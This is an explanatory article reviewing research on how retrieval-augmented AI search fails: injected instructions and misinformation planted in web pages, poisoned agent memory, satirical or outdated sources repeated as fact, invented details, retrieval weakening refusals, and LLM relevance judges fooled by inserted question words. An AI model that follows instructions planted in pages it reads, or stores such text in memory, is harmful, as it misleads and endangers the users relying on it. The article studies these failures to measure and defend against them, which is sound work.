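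The tests covered 17 models. When the system searched once with the user's exact question, the attack succeeded in 63% of cases on average. When the model could decide what to search for, up to three times, the average fell to 49%. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 mini gave the harmful result in 90.5% of cases with the single search, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4.6% when it controlled its own searches. Misinformation was the hardest problem, succeeding 73% of the time on average in the single-search design, compared with 55% for injected instructions.

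Forcing GPT-4.1 mini to use nine searches instead of three reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 37%. This is consistent with the exposure formula because the benchmark adds the unreliable page only to the first search, so every later search brings in real results that may correct it. On the open web, later searches could also bring in more bad pages, so reading more helps an agent only if the extra pages are mostly sound and the agent compares them.

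Dong and colleagues caution against treating these success rates as failure rates in real use. They kept only test cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, which raises the averages. Unreliable results can still do harm outside tests. The paper describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub.

### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes or records of past tasks and search them later. This memory works like a RAG collection that the agent writes for itself. If an agent saves a false claim or an instruction from a hostile page, the record becomes a planted document and may affect later tasks that don't involve the original page. Xu and colleagues list three such attacks (AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA), whose planted records can influence what an agent retrieves, plans or does.

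Co-STORM has a short-lived version of the problem. Its agents share a store of findings while they work on a report, and if one agent cites a planted claim even once, the claim stays in the store. In the snippet test, the claim entered the store every time the search returned the altered page, and about half of the resulting reports repeated it.

If an agent's memory lasts between tasks, a hostile page it read in the third task could still influence the twentieth. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile and an agent reads 26 pages per task. Again assuming independence, the chance of meeting a hostile page is 2.6% in any one task, but 41% over 20 tasks (520 pages). The 41% is an upper limit on the chance of harm through memory, since the agent must also save the hostile text, retrieve it later and act on it. A long-lived memory may also hold personal information, which makes it a target for the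 extraction attacks described above.

### Voice chatbots that face customers

Organisations have begun to offer customers chatbots that can look up information and provide services. Christopher Leckie, who researches machine learning and network security at the University of Melbourne, made these systems the main subject of his keynote at the VulGen'26 (2026) workshop. In his abstract, he argues that the freedom to say anything to such a system creates a new attack surface, and that organisations feel pressure to launch these services quickly while their methods for testing them are still immature. His group is building a test range where researchers can study attacks on generative AI and ways to detect and stop them.

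The abstract contains no measurements, so it gives reason to investigate voice chatbots but doesn't show how often they fail. The conditions behind EchoLeak suggest why they deserve attention. If an internet provider's voice chatbot can open customer accounts, it takes untrusted input from callers, has access to private text, and can reveal that text in its spoken replies. The caller doesn't need to plant a message or find a hidden route for the data. The provider can't remove the spoken reply without removing the service, so its main protection is to limit which accounts the chatbot can open for each caller.

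## Wrong answers without an attacker, and how users rely on them

A customer who asks an assistant whether an internet provider is reliable can get a wrong answer even if nobody has planted a page or hidden an instruction. The retriever may miss the provider's outage log and return a three-year-old log or a comedian's complaint, which the generator treats as current fact. Two review sites may give different outage counts. The generator may also add a detail that none of the pages contains, or link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it.

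These errors begin at different stages, so fixing one may not fix the others. A better retriever, for instance, can't stop the generator from inventing a detail.

### When the right document is missing

Readers can seldom tell that retrieval has failed, because the generator writes just as fluently whether or not it receives the right documents. Researchers have measured retrieval failures in generative retrieval, where the model learns the document collection during training. Given a query, the model generates a document's identifier token by token. The identifier may be the title of a Wikipedia page, in which case an index of valid titles limits what the model can produce.

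Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models*, compared two generative retrieval models, BART and CorpusBrain, with BM25 and a dense retriever, DPR. They used KILT, a collection of tasks that require finding the right Wikipedia pages. The score is the share of a query's *R* relevant pages that appear among the top *R* results. On the kinds of query used in training, CorpusBrain averaged 72.5% across eight datasets and BART 68.0%, compared with 38.2% for BM25 and 30.6% for DPR.

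The researchers then reworded the queries automatically. The table gives the scores on FEVER, a set of claims to be checked against Wikipedia.

| Retriever | Original wording | Misspelt | Common words removed | Synonyms substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.1% | 31.8% | 49.2% | 39.5% |
| DPR | 52.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% | 34.8% |
| BART | 79.6% | 20.7% | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| CorpusBrain | 81.4% | 26.0% | 41.8% | 40.6% |

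Misspellings cut CorpusBrain's score by two-thirds, to below BM25's, possibly because the model builds the title one token at a time from the query, so a garbled word can send it towards the wrong title from the start. The drop was smaller on Natural Questions, which contains real web searches. CorpusBrain's score there fell from 57.6% to 28.1% with misspellings and to 50.1% with synonyms, but was still higher than BM25's in both cases.

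A system that rewrites questions before searching could correct their spelling. But ChatGPT's model writes keyword-style searches, which tend to leave out common words, and removing those words halved CorpusBrain's score on FEVER.

CorpusBrain also performed worse on unfamiliar data. It scored 33.4% on Natural Questions after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several pages, compared with 57.6% after training on Natural Questions itself. In entity linking, where the task is to find the page for a name in a text, a version trained on question answering scored 8.1% instead of 90.7%. The drop was much smaller in fact checking, where the same version scored 79.2% instead of 81.4%.

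To imitate a growing collection, the researchers trained the models on 60% of Wikipedia's pages and then added the rest. On the fact-checking task, CorpusBrain scored 78.8% for queries about the old pages and 56.7% for queries involving new pages. The paper concludes that generative models handle new documents better than DPR, but its figures only partly support this. On the queries involving new pages, CorpusBrain scored below DPR in three of the five tasks, and BART did so in one.

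DPR may also have been a weak baseline in the main comparison. It scored 25.5% on dialogue with the full collection but 49.2% in the test with 60% of the pages, while BM25 barely changed (27.5% and 26.0%). Both generative models are small by current standards, and a modern language model would probably handle misspelt words better. New pages are likely to remain a harder problem for any retriever that learns its collection during training. A 2025 survey by several of the same researchers covers such failures alongside deliberate attacks, and Sun and colleagues chose it as reference material for the VulGen workshop's group discussions.

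### Outdated, joking and conflicting pages

A retriever can also find a relevant page that the generator should not take literally. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists grade news answers from four assistants. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini answered with lines from a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke, and presented them as factual information from Radio France. It also added words to a quotation, and its link led to another publisher's video that contained none of the information.

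Old pages are harder to recognise as unreliable than jokes, since they may have been correct when they were written. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that leading chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, which matters when the question is about someone's rights or benefits. Staff at the British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to the chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions.

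Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave one rule for the whole UK on subjects where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Two official pages on such a subject can disagree and both be right. When pages contradict each other outright, the generator may repeat the wrong one. In the PoisonedRAG tests, systems given one false passage and four genuine ones produced the false answer about half the time, and an honest mistake on a web page could presumably have the same effect.

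### What the generator adds

Sometimes the generator invents the false detail, which researchers call a hallucination. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports on an experiment by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, who asked seven chatbots for Québec's top news every day for a month. After a search for a missing toddler, Grok claimed that the child's mother had abandoned her to go on holiday, which no outlet had reported. ChatGPT wrote that an incident had "reignited the debate on road safety", but the article it cited contained no such debate.

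Good documents reduce these errors considerably. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five open models 1,000 harmless factual questions. The models answered 4–10% correctly without documents and 82–92% with a passage containing the answer. When distracting passages accompanied limited evidence, accuracy fell to 20–33%. These models could use evidence well, but they often failed to pick it out from other material.

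### Safe documents and less safe answers

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that it made 8 of 11 models produce more unsafe output, even from safe documents, a result cited in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026). Each model was given 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the answers. A document counted as unsafe only if Llama Guard 2 and a second model both classified it that way.

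The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents were much more dangerous when they appeared, but they appeared for only 5.3% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate with retrieval was therefore

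0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Most of its unsafe answers came when the documents were safe. In some cases, a model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it drew on its own knowledge despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct questions but does not cover requests to summarise sources.

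Gemma's low rate is misleading. It also refused 22% of harmless questions when it had documents to read, so it probably seemed safer partly because it read them poorly. The versions with and without documents also used different instructions, so the comparison changed two things at once.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes in September 2026. They gave five newer open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents on random safe subjects, documents on the same subject without the answer, and a set of documents that included the answer. All the documents came from Wikipedia. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it.

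Every model was least safe when the documents contained the answer and safest with random documents, so length alone can't explain the effect. Documents on the same subject clearly raised the unsafe rate for Qwen-2.5-7B and raised it slightly for Phi-4. The rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed about the same or fell. The earlier finding holds for only some models. Neither study is a good guide to the latest commercial models, since the second tested none and the first used models from 2024 or earlier.

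### Citation recall and citation precision

A link lets a reader check a sentence only if the linked page supports it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, proposed two measures of this:

- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences about the outside world that their citations fully support.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany.

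A citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts towards precision if the sentence's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone. Suppose an assistant gives this four-sentence answer about an internet provider:

| Sentence | Citations | What the cited pages contain | Sentence fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider serves two million homes. | A | A gives this figure. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
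| It had three major outages last year and paid refunds. | B, C | B lists the outages and C describes the refunds. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It repairs most faults within four hours. | A, D | A doesn't mention repairs, and D is about another company. | No | 0 of 2 |
| Most of its customers are satisfied. | none | – | No | – |

Citation recall = 2 supported sentences / 4 sentences = 50%

Citation precision = 3 supporting citations / 5 citations = 60%

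An engine could raise its recall by citing dozens of pages after every sentence, but its precision would fall. Neither measure shows whether a sentence is true. The provider may in fact repair most faults within four hours. Page A may have the number of homes wrong, and a planted document can fully support a false sentence.

Liu, Zhang and Liang applied the measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. Thirty-four people judged the answers, with 1,450 queries per engine. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision averaged 74.5%. The test excluded ChatGPT and Google's Bard because they didn't yet provide citations.

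The judges also rated how helpful the answers seemed, and those ratings fell as citation precision rose (a correlation of −0.96). A correlation this strong presumably compares averages for just the four engines. The researchers suggest that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but filled answers with irrelevant text.

### Audits of Google's AI Overviews

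AI Overviews are the generated answers above Google's search results. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical answers, they are now the first result that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see. Two larger tests give very different impressions of how well the cited pages support the generated answers.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used an automatic verifier to compare each claim with the cited pages. The verifier found clear, literal support for 84.6% of the claims. The rest had only implied support, had conflicting or contradictory sources, or concerned something the cited pages didn't address. Two people relabelled a sample of 100 verdicts, and the verifier agreed with their final labels on 98, for an accuracy of 95.6% after weighting by how common each verdict was. The step that split overviews into claims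 missed about one fact in six.

The AI company Oumi tested the overviews for the *New York Times* with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The Decoder reports that 85% of answers were correct in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after the change to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages failed to verify rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable:

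Gemini 2: 0.85 × 0.63 = 54%

Gemini 3: 0.91 × 0.44 = 40%

By this measure, the newer version gave more correct answers but fewer that a reader could confirm from its links. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

The two tests contradict each other less than they seem to, because one counts supported claims and the other counts fully supported answers. Search Engine Land explains that Oumi called an answer "ungrounded" if the links didn't fully support it, so one unsupported claim was enough. If each claim independently has an 84.6% chance of clear support, the chance that all *n* claims in an answer have it is 0.846ⁿ. This is 43% for five claims, close to Oumi's 44%, and 11% for 13 claims, the average number per answer in the larger audit. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the real chance of a fully supported answer higher. The tests also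 used different questions, but the difference in what they counted could alone produce a gap of this size.

The rise from 51.5% to 84.6% since 2023 overstates the improvement, because the first study scored whole sentences, which often contain several claims.

An accurate, well-cited answer can also do harm by leaving out information, such as when a parent should call a doctor. Citation measures don't detect such omissions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined results for 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. According to *Does the Citation Matter?*, the audit found that the vast majority of overviews omitted basic medical safeguards.

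### Audits of news answers

The EBU and BBC study used human graders, as the 2023 citation study had. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

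| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the overall figure considerably. The average for the other three assistants is about 34%.

The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This probably made sourcing errors more likely, because the assistant had to find suitable pages on one site. It also meant that journalists were often judging how an assistant had used their own employer's work. They would know that work well but might be stricter than an outside reader. Assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study, so some errors may come from questions they would once have declined.

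In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The comparison is approximate because the questions and product versions were not all the same.

Later tests have been smaller. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, that found results similar to those in other countries. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that EBU members were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures when it argued for regulation in July 2026. The assistants have changed a lot since 2025, so the percentages may no longer be accurate.

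Roy tested links more strictly when he got his news from chatbots for a month, because he asked for the exact address of an article. Of the 839 addresses he received, 311 led to an article, and only 142 (17% of the total) led to one that matched the chatbot's summary. One person did all the grading, on news from one province, and Roy pooled the results of seven chatbots that may have differed widely.

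### Whether people notice errors

More people now get news from AI assistants. The Reuters Institute's annual survey put weekly use at 7% in 2025, and Advanced Television gives 10% for 2026. In a BBC survey published alongside the news audit, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

Such surveys record what people say about themselves. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues instead randomly assigned people to research and compare products using either a conventional search engine or one based on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was reliable, but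 they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong.

Si, Goyal and colleagues found much the same pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), where people judged whether claims were true. Reading a model's explanation was quicker than reading retrieved passages and led to similar accuracy overall, but people relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Showing both the explanation and the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

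In these experiments, the model therefore saved users time without a general loss of accuracy, but relying on it hurt them on the questions it got wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always accepts its answers will be too. That may be better than they would do with a hurried search of their own, but they will have no warning when an answer is wrong.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues warned users by colouring the parts of an answer that were more likely to be wrong. People then spotted far more of the errors and made better decisions, while most other measures, including their speed, hardly changed. Such a warning requires the system to have a usable estimate of its own reliability.

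### Whether people open the citations

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Browsing records suggest a lower rate on Google. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, participants clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that need no further reading.

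Reference links affect even users who never open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a randomised experiment with a large US sample, found that people trusted generative search less than conventional search on average. Adding reference links raised their trust, even when the links were wrong or invented. A generative search engine can therefore gain credibility from citations that don't support its answers.

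### Opinions and learning

Generative search may also change which questions people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research a contested issue with either conventional or conversational search. Those using conversational search asked more questions that favoured the opinion they already held, a bias that arose before any false statement could mislead them. A model whose answers supported that opinion strengthened the bias.

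In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), Melumad and Yun report seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it for someone else. Those who had read the summary felt they had learned less deeply, even when the core facts were the same. Their advice was shorter and less original, and other people were less inclined to follow it. People still felt they had learned less from the summary when it included live web links.

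Melumad and Yun's experiments are the closest experimental evidence for the "intellectual laziness" that Sun and colleagues list as a human-centred impact of generative systems. Sun and colleagues cite no study for the phrase, which implies a lasting change in habits. Melumad and Yun measured only how much effort and understanding people put into one piece of advice soon after one search. People who save effort on a routine question may use it on something else. Researchers would have to follow them for months to find out whether they become less willing to think for themselves.

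## Bias when language models judge, rank and write documents

To measure how often a search system fails, someone has to judge which documents answer a question. Language models now make many of these judgments. They also rank documents and write some of them, so similar models may write a document, rank it highly and then judge whether it answers the question.

### How researchers score a search system

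A test collection consists of documents, questions and relevance judgements, which record how well a document answers a question. At TREC, the evaluation series run by NIST, assessors often use grades from 0 (nothing to do with the question) to 3 (contains the exact answer).

In the original Cranfield experiment, published in 1967, people judged every document. That is impossible for a web-sized collection, so TREC pools the top documents from each participating system, and assessors judge only those. This method assumes that all good systems find much the same relevant documents. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that newer systems often return documents that no one has judged. Generated answers are even harder to evaluate, because many wordings can be equally good and changing one word can make an answer wrong.

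Researchers then turn the grades into a score. A common one is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). The document at rank *i* adds a gain that grows with its grade, divided by a factor that grows with its rank:

DCG = Σ gain*ᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

A score of 1 means that no other order would do better.

### Why language models supply the judgements

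An LLM judge is a language model that grades documents or answers in place of a human assessor. It is fast and cheap. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025), labelling 4,222 passages cost $2.63 with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4. Human assessors are also inconsistent. After reading an excellent document, an assessor may grade later ones more strictly, whereas a model can grade each passage separately.

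Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside expert assessors since late 2022, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025). In Microsoft's tests, the models matched the preferences of real searchers better than outside human judges did. Trained assessors still check the models' labels regularly. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reproduced Bing's method in the free software *UMBRELA*, which TREC used in 2024 to judge the retrieval step of RAG systems.

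### How a biased judge reverses a result

An LLM judge's errors can change the ranking of systems when they favour one system. Even many errors can leave the ranking unchanged if they affect every system equally, as when the judge adds the same amount to every grade.

Suppose two search systems each return three passages about an internet provider's reliability. The grades below are invented, and each system's score is the average of its passages' grades.

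| System | Passage | Human grade | LLM judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outage log | 3 | 3 |
| A | Regulator's report | 2 | 2 |
| A | Forum post | 1 | 1 |
| B | AI-written buying guide | 2 | 3 |
| B | AI-written review summary | 2 | 3 |
| B | Unrelated page containing the question | 0 | 1 |
| **A** | **Average** | **2.00** | **2.00** |
| **B** | **Average** | **1.33** | **2.33** |

The judge's grades match the human's on half of the passages and never differ by more than one. The judge still picks the wrong system because all of its errors favor B.

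### Preference for a model's own text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri measured how strongly models favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) uses Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 dialogues in which people compared answers from two models. The researchers asked eight models to make the same comparisons, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position. They defined the bias as

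P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred its rival's. Its bias score, the difference between these two rates, was 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Three of the weaker open models had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

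This measure may not isolate a preference for the model's *own* text. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs behind those percentages. A judge that had learned which style of answer usually wins would also agree with people more often when GPT-4 won. A weak model that had learned this would undervalue its own answers, as some did.

The proposed explanation is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

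exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the models for which they could calculate perplexity favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the models had written them. Models may therefore favour their own text only because it is familiar. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexity values from GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so this explanation remains untested for that model.

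Dietz and colleagues call this problem "LLM narcissism" and apply it to search, although the Chatbot Arena result concerns conversation. Balog and colleagues looked for the effect in relevance judgements and did not find it. They took 4,000 question-passage pairs, had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite every passage, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades than the originals. The test covers one pair of models from one family, so other pairs may behave differently. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a later study of open-ended tasks, tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the last stage of training.

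### When the ranker and the judge are alike

Ranking and judging are nearly the same task, since both estimate how relevant a document is to a question. If a system ranks documents with a model similar to the model that judges its results, the two are likely to make the same mistakes, and the judge will score the system's mistakes as correct, a problem researchers call circularity.

Dietz and colleagues demonstrated it with the 60 best retrieval systems from TREC's 2024 RAG track. They compared the order of the systems under UMBRELA with the order under human judgements, using Kendall's τ:

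τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

With the systems as submitted, τ was 0.84, so the two methods ordered 8% of system pairs differently. The researchers then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and repeated the comparison. τ fell to 0.63, with 18% of pairs in the opposite order. Among the top 20 systems it was 0.44, with 28% of pairs in the opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judges.

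Human judges also found that the reordering had improved the systems. UMBRELA is therefore a good ranker, but it is no longer reliable for evaluating systems that contain it. The experiment is an extreme case, because the systems ranked by the same grades that were later used to score them. The reordering also made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to put in order, so some of the extra disagreement may be unrelated to circularity.

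Balog and colleagues tested a more ordinary case, in which the ranker and the judge were different models. They reordered the same BM25 results with several rerankers. For comparison, they built "oracle" rankings from the human grades, one perfect and others with deliberate errors. The table gives NDCG for the first ten results on the 2019 questions.

| Ranking | Human judges | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
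| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as reranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Human order with the top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Human order | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro placed both rerankers above the ranking that people considered best. RankT5 comes from a different model family, so the bias doesn't require the judge and the reranker to be closely related. But the human evaluation is also circular, because it scores the oracle rankings with the same human grades used to build them. Other assessors would probably have given those rankings a lower score. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence that the rerankers are overrated, though it still shows that language models agree with one another in ways that people don't.

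The bias seems stronger when the judge is more closely related to the system it judges. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used rerankers as judges and found that each judge gave the highest ratings to the reranker it was made from, followed by others of the same family, then the rest.

### Query words in an irrelevant passage

Alaofi and colleagues examined the cases in which nine language models disagreed with TREC's human assessors. The models' most common error was to label an irrelevant passage relevant, often when it contained words from the question. The assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant. GPT-4 with a basic prompt labelled 53% relevant, and the assessors agreed with only 56% of those labels, compared with 92% of its "not relevant" labels. GPT-4o, a newer model, labelled 32% relevant.

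To test whether the words themselves caused the error, the researchers built passages from 100 randomly chosen words and inserted the question at a random point. The passages were nonsense, so the right grade was always 0. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them the top grade. Asking for an explanation reduced the error. The models made more mistakes overall when the question was added to real but irrelevant passages, though GPT-4 mostly gave those a grade of only 1.

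Inserting a direct claim that the passage "contains the exact answer" was less effective than inserting the question. Apart from Command-R+, the larger models always gave a 0 to random words containing this claim. However, language models used as rerankers sometimes follow such injected text, as the product-search tests showed.

Models that agreed well with people overall could still be misled by these tricks, so checking only average agreement would miss the problem. People can also be swayed by matching words. GPT-4o resisted the random-word test well. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that inserted query words hardly affected two other LLM judges, but inserting whole sentences easily misled them, so a model that resists one trick may still be vulnerable to another.

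This weakness could also distort security tests. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts begin with the user's question, so a judge that favors texts containing the question's words could grade them as relevant, and the attack would look like a successful search.

### Can language models replace human assessors?

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared UMBRELA's relevance judgements with those of human assessors on 77 sets of results from 19 teams at TREC. Both ranked the systems in much the same order on three measures, although the human assessors were stricter. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's judgements "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring system performance. They also tried having people edit the model's labels or judge only the passages it had let through, but neither was clearly better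 than using the model alone.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) replied in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. They argued that agreement between automatic and human judging across a whole field of systems is little evidence of agreement on the best ones, where progress takes place. They also showed that a team that knows the judging method can exploit it. One submission built to do so came fifth under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

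The two sides mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about how widely the high correlation holds. The later study by Dietz and colleagues reproduced it for the systems as submitted, few of which contained an LLM evaluator. A correlation across many systems partly reflects how much those systems differ, since almost any judge can tell a very good system from a poor one. In the tests by Balog and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro's τ was 0.60 for the 2019 oracle rankings alone, but 0.08 when BM25 and the rerankers were included.

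Good agreement on the order of systems can also hide poor agreement on individual documents. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which the two orders matched perfectly, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found labelling errors concentrated in certain kinds of question, including requests for definitions, questions about policy and ambiguous questions.

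The reliability of LLM judges also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese, found that LLM judges graded too generously. They were still usable for comparing systems by NDCG or by the position of the first relevant result, but not by precision or recall in the first ten results. These last two measures ignore order within the first ten, so a false "relevant" label counts as much in tenth place as in first.

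An LLM judge therefore looks adequate for sorting a broad set of systems when none contains a similar model. It is much less reliable for showing that a new system beats several strong rivals, which is the usual claim in a research paper. Using one safely is also getting harder as more search systems include language models. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) acknowledges that this limits its own results, which come from systems submitted to TREC before 2024. It also warns that the judges may have seen the public test collections during training, which would inflate their measured agreement with people.

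### Synthetic questions and documents

A language model can also write the test questions or the documents. Sun and colleagues list bias from this synthetic data as a separate vulnerability and cite 2025 work by Rahmani and colleagues on using such data in evaluation.

Using a language model to write test questions is a likely source of bias. A model that writes a question from a passage may reuse the passage's words or ask only about its main point, whereas a real person often doesn't know the right terms. A retriever that matches words would then seem better than it is. If the same model also grades the results, the same criteria for relevance affect both the questions and the grades. Grading with a different model might not help much, because many models are trained on similar text.

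Synthetic data lets the design company Canva test private file search without reading its users' files, as Dietz and colleagues describe. A language model invents a target file, other files that are similar or dissimilar to it, and searches that should find it. The correct result is known from the start, so no judge is needed. Canva bases the searches on anonymous statistics about real use, and later tests promising changes on people. The search system itself contained no language model, which avoided the most obvious form of circularity.

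The risk grows when synthetic data is used for training. If a judge's labels train a retriever, and the retriever's results help train the next judge, each round can reinforce the errors of the last. Dietz and colleagues suggest checking every round against the same set of human labels. If agreement with those labels fell, that would be a sign that training was drifting from what people find useful.

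### Source bias

Source bias is a retriever's tendency to rank AI-written text above human text with the same content. Dai and colleagues reported it in 2024. They simply asked a language model to rewrite human-written texts, and human assessors confirmed that the rewritten versions were as relevant as the originals. Neural retrievers still tended to rank the rewritten versions higher.

The measure used in this research compares a retriever's score for finding the relevant human texts with its score for finding the relevant AI texts:

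Relative Δ = (human score − AI score) / ((human score + AI score) / 2) × 100

A negative value means the retriever favours AI text. At −22.7, the AI score is about 1.26 times the human score, and at −117.2 it is about 3.8 times the human score.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why retrievers prefer AI-written text. Dai and colleagues pointed to similarities between retrievers and language models, which share an architecture and much of their early training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews two other explanations, a preference for text with low perplexity, much as Wataoka and colleagues suggested for judges, and a mismatch between the kinds of text involved. The paper itself attributes the bias to the examples used to train retrievers to recognise relevance. If the relevant passages in those examples also share certain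 surface features, the retriever can learn to favour those features, and AI-written text may have more of them.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also disputes that the bias is built into dense retrievers. It reproduced the original finding, then tested retrievers not yet trained on relevance labels and found that their preferences varied. The table shows Relative Δ, based on the first result only, for one of these retrievers, E5, before and after that training.

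| E5 retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on relevance labels | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| After training on relevance labels | −22.7 | −29.4 |

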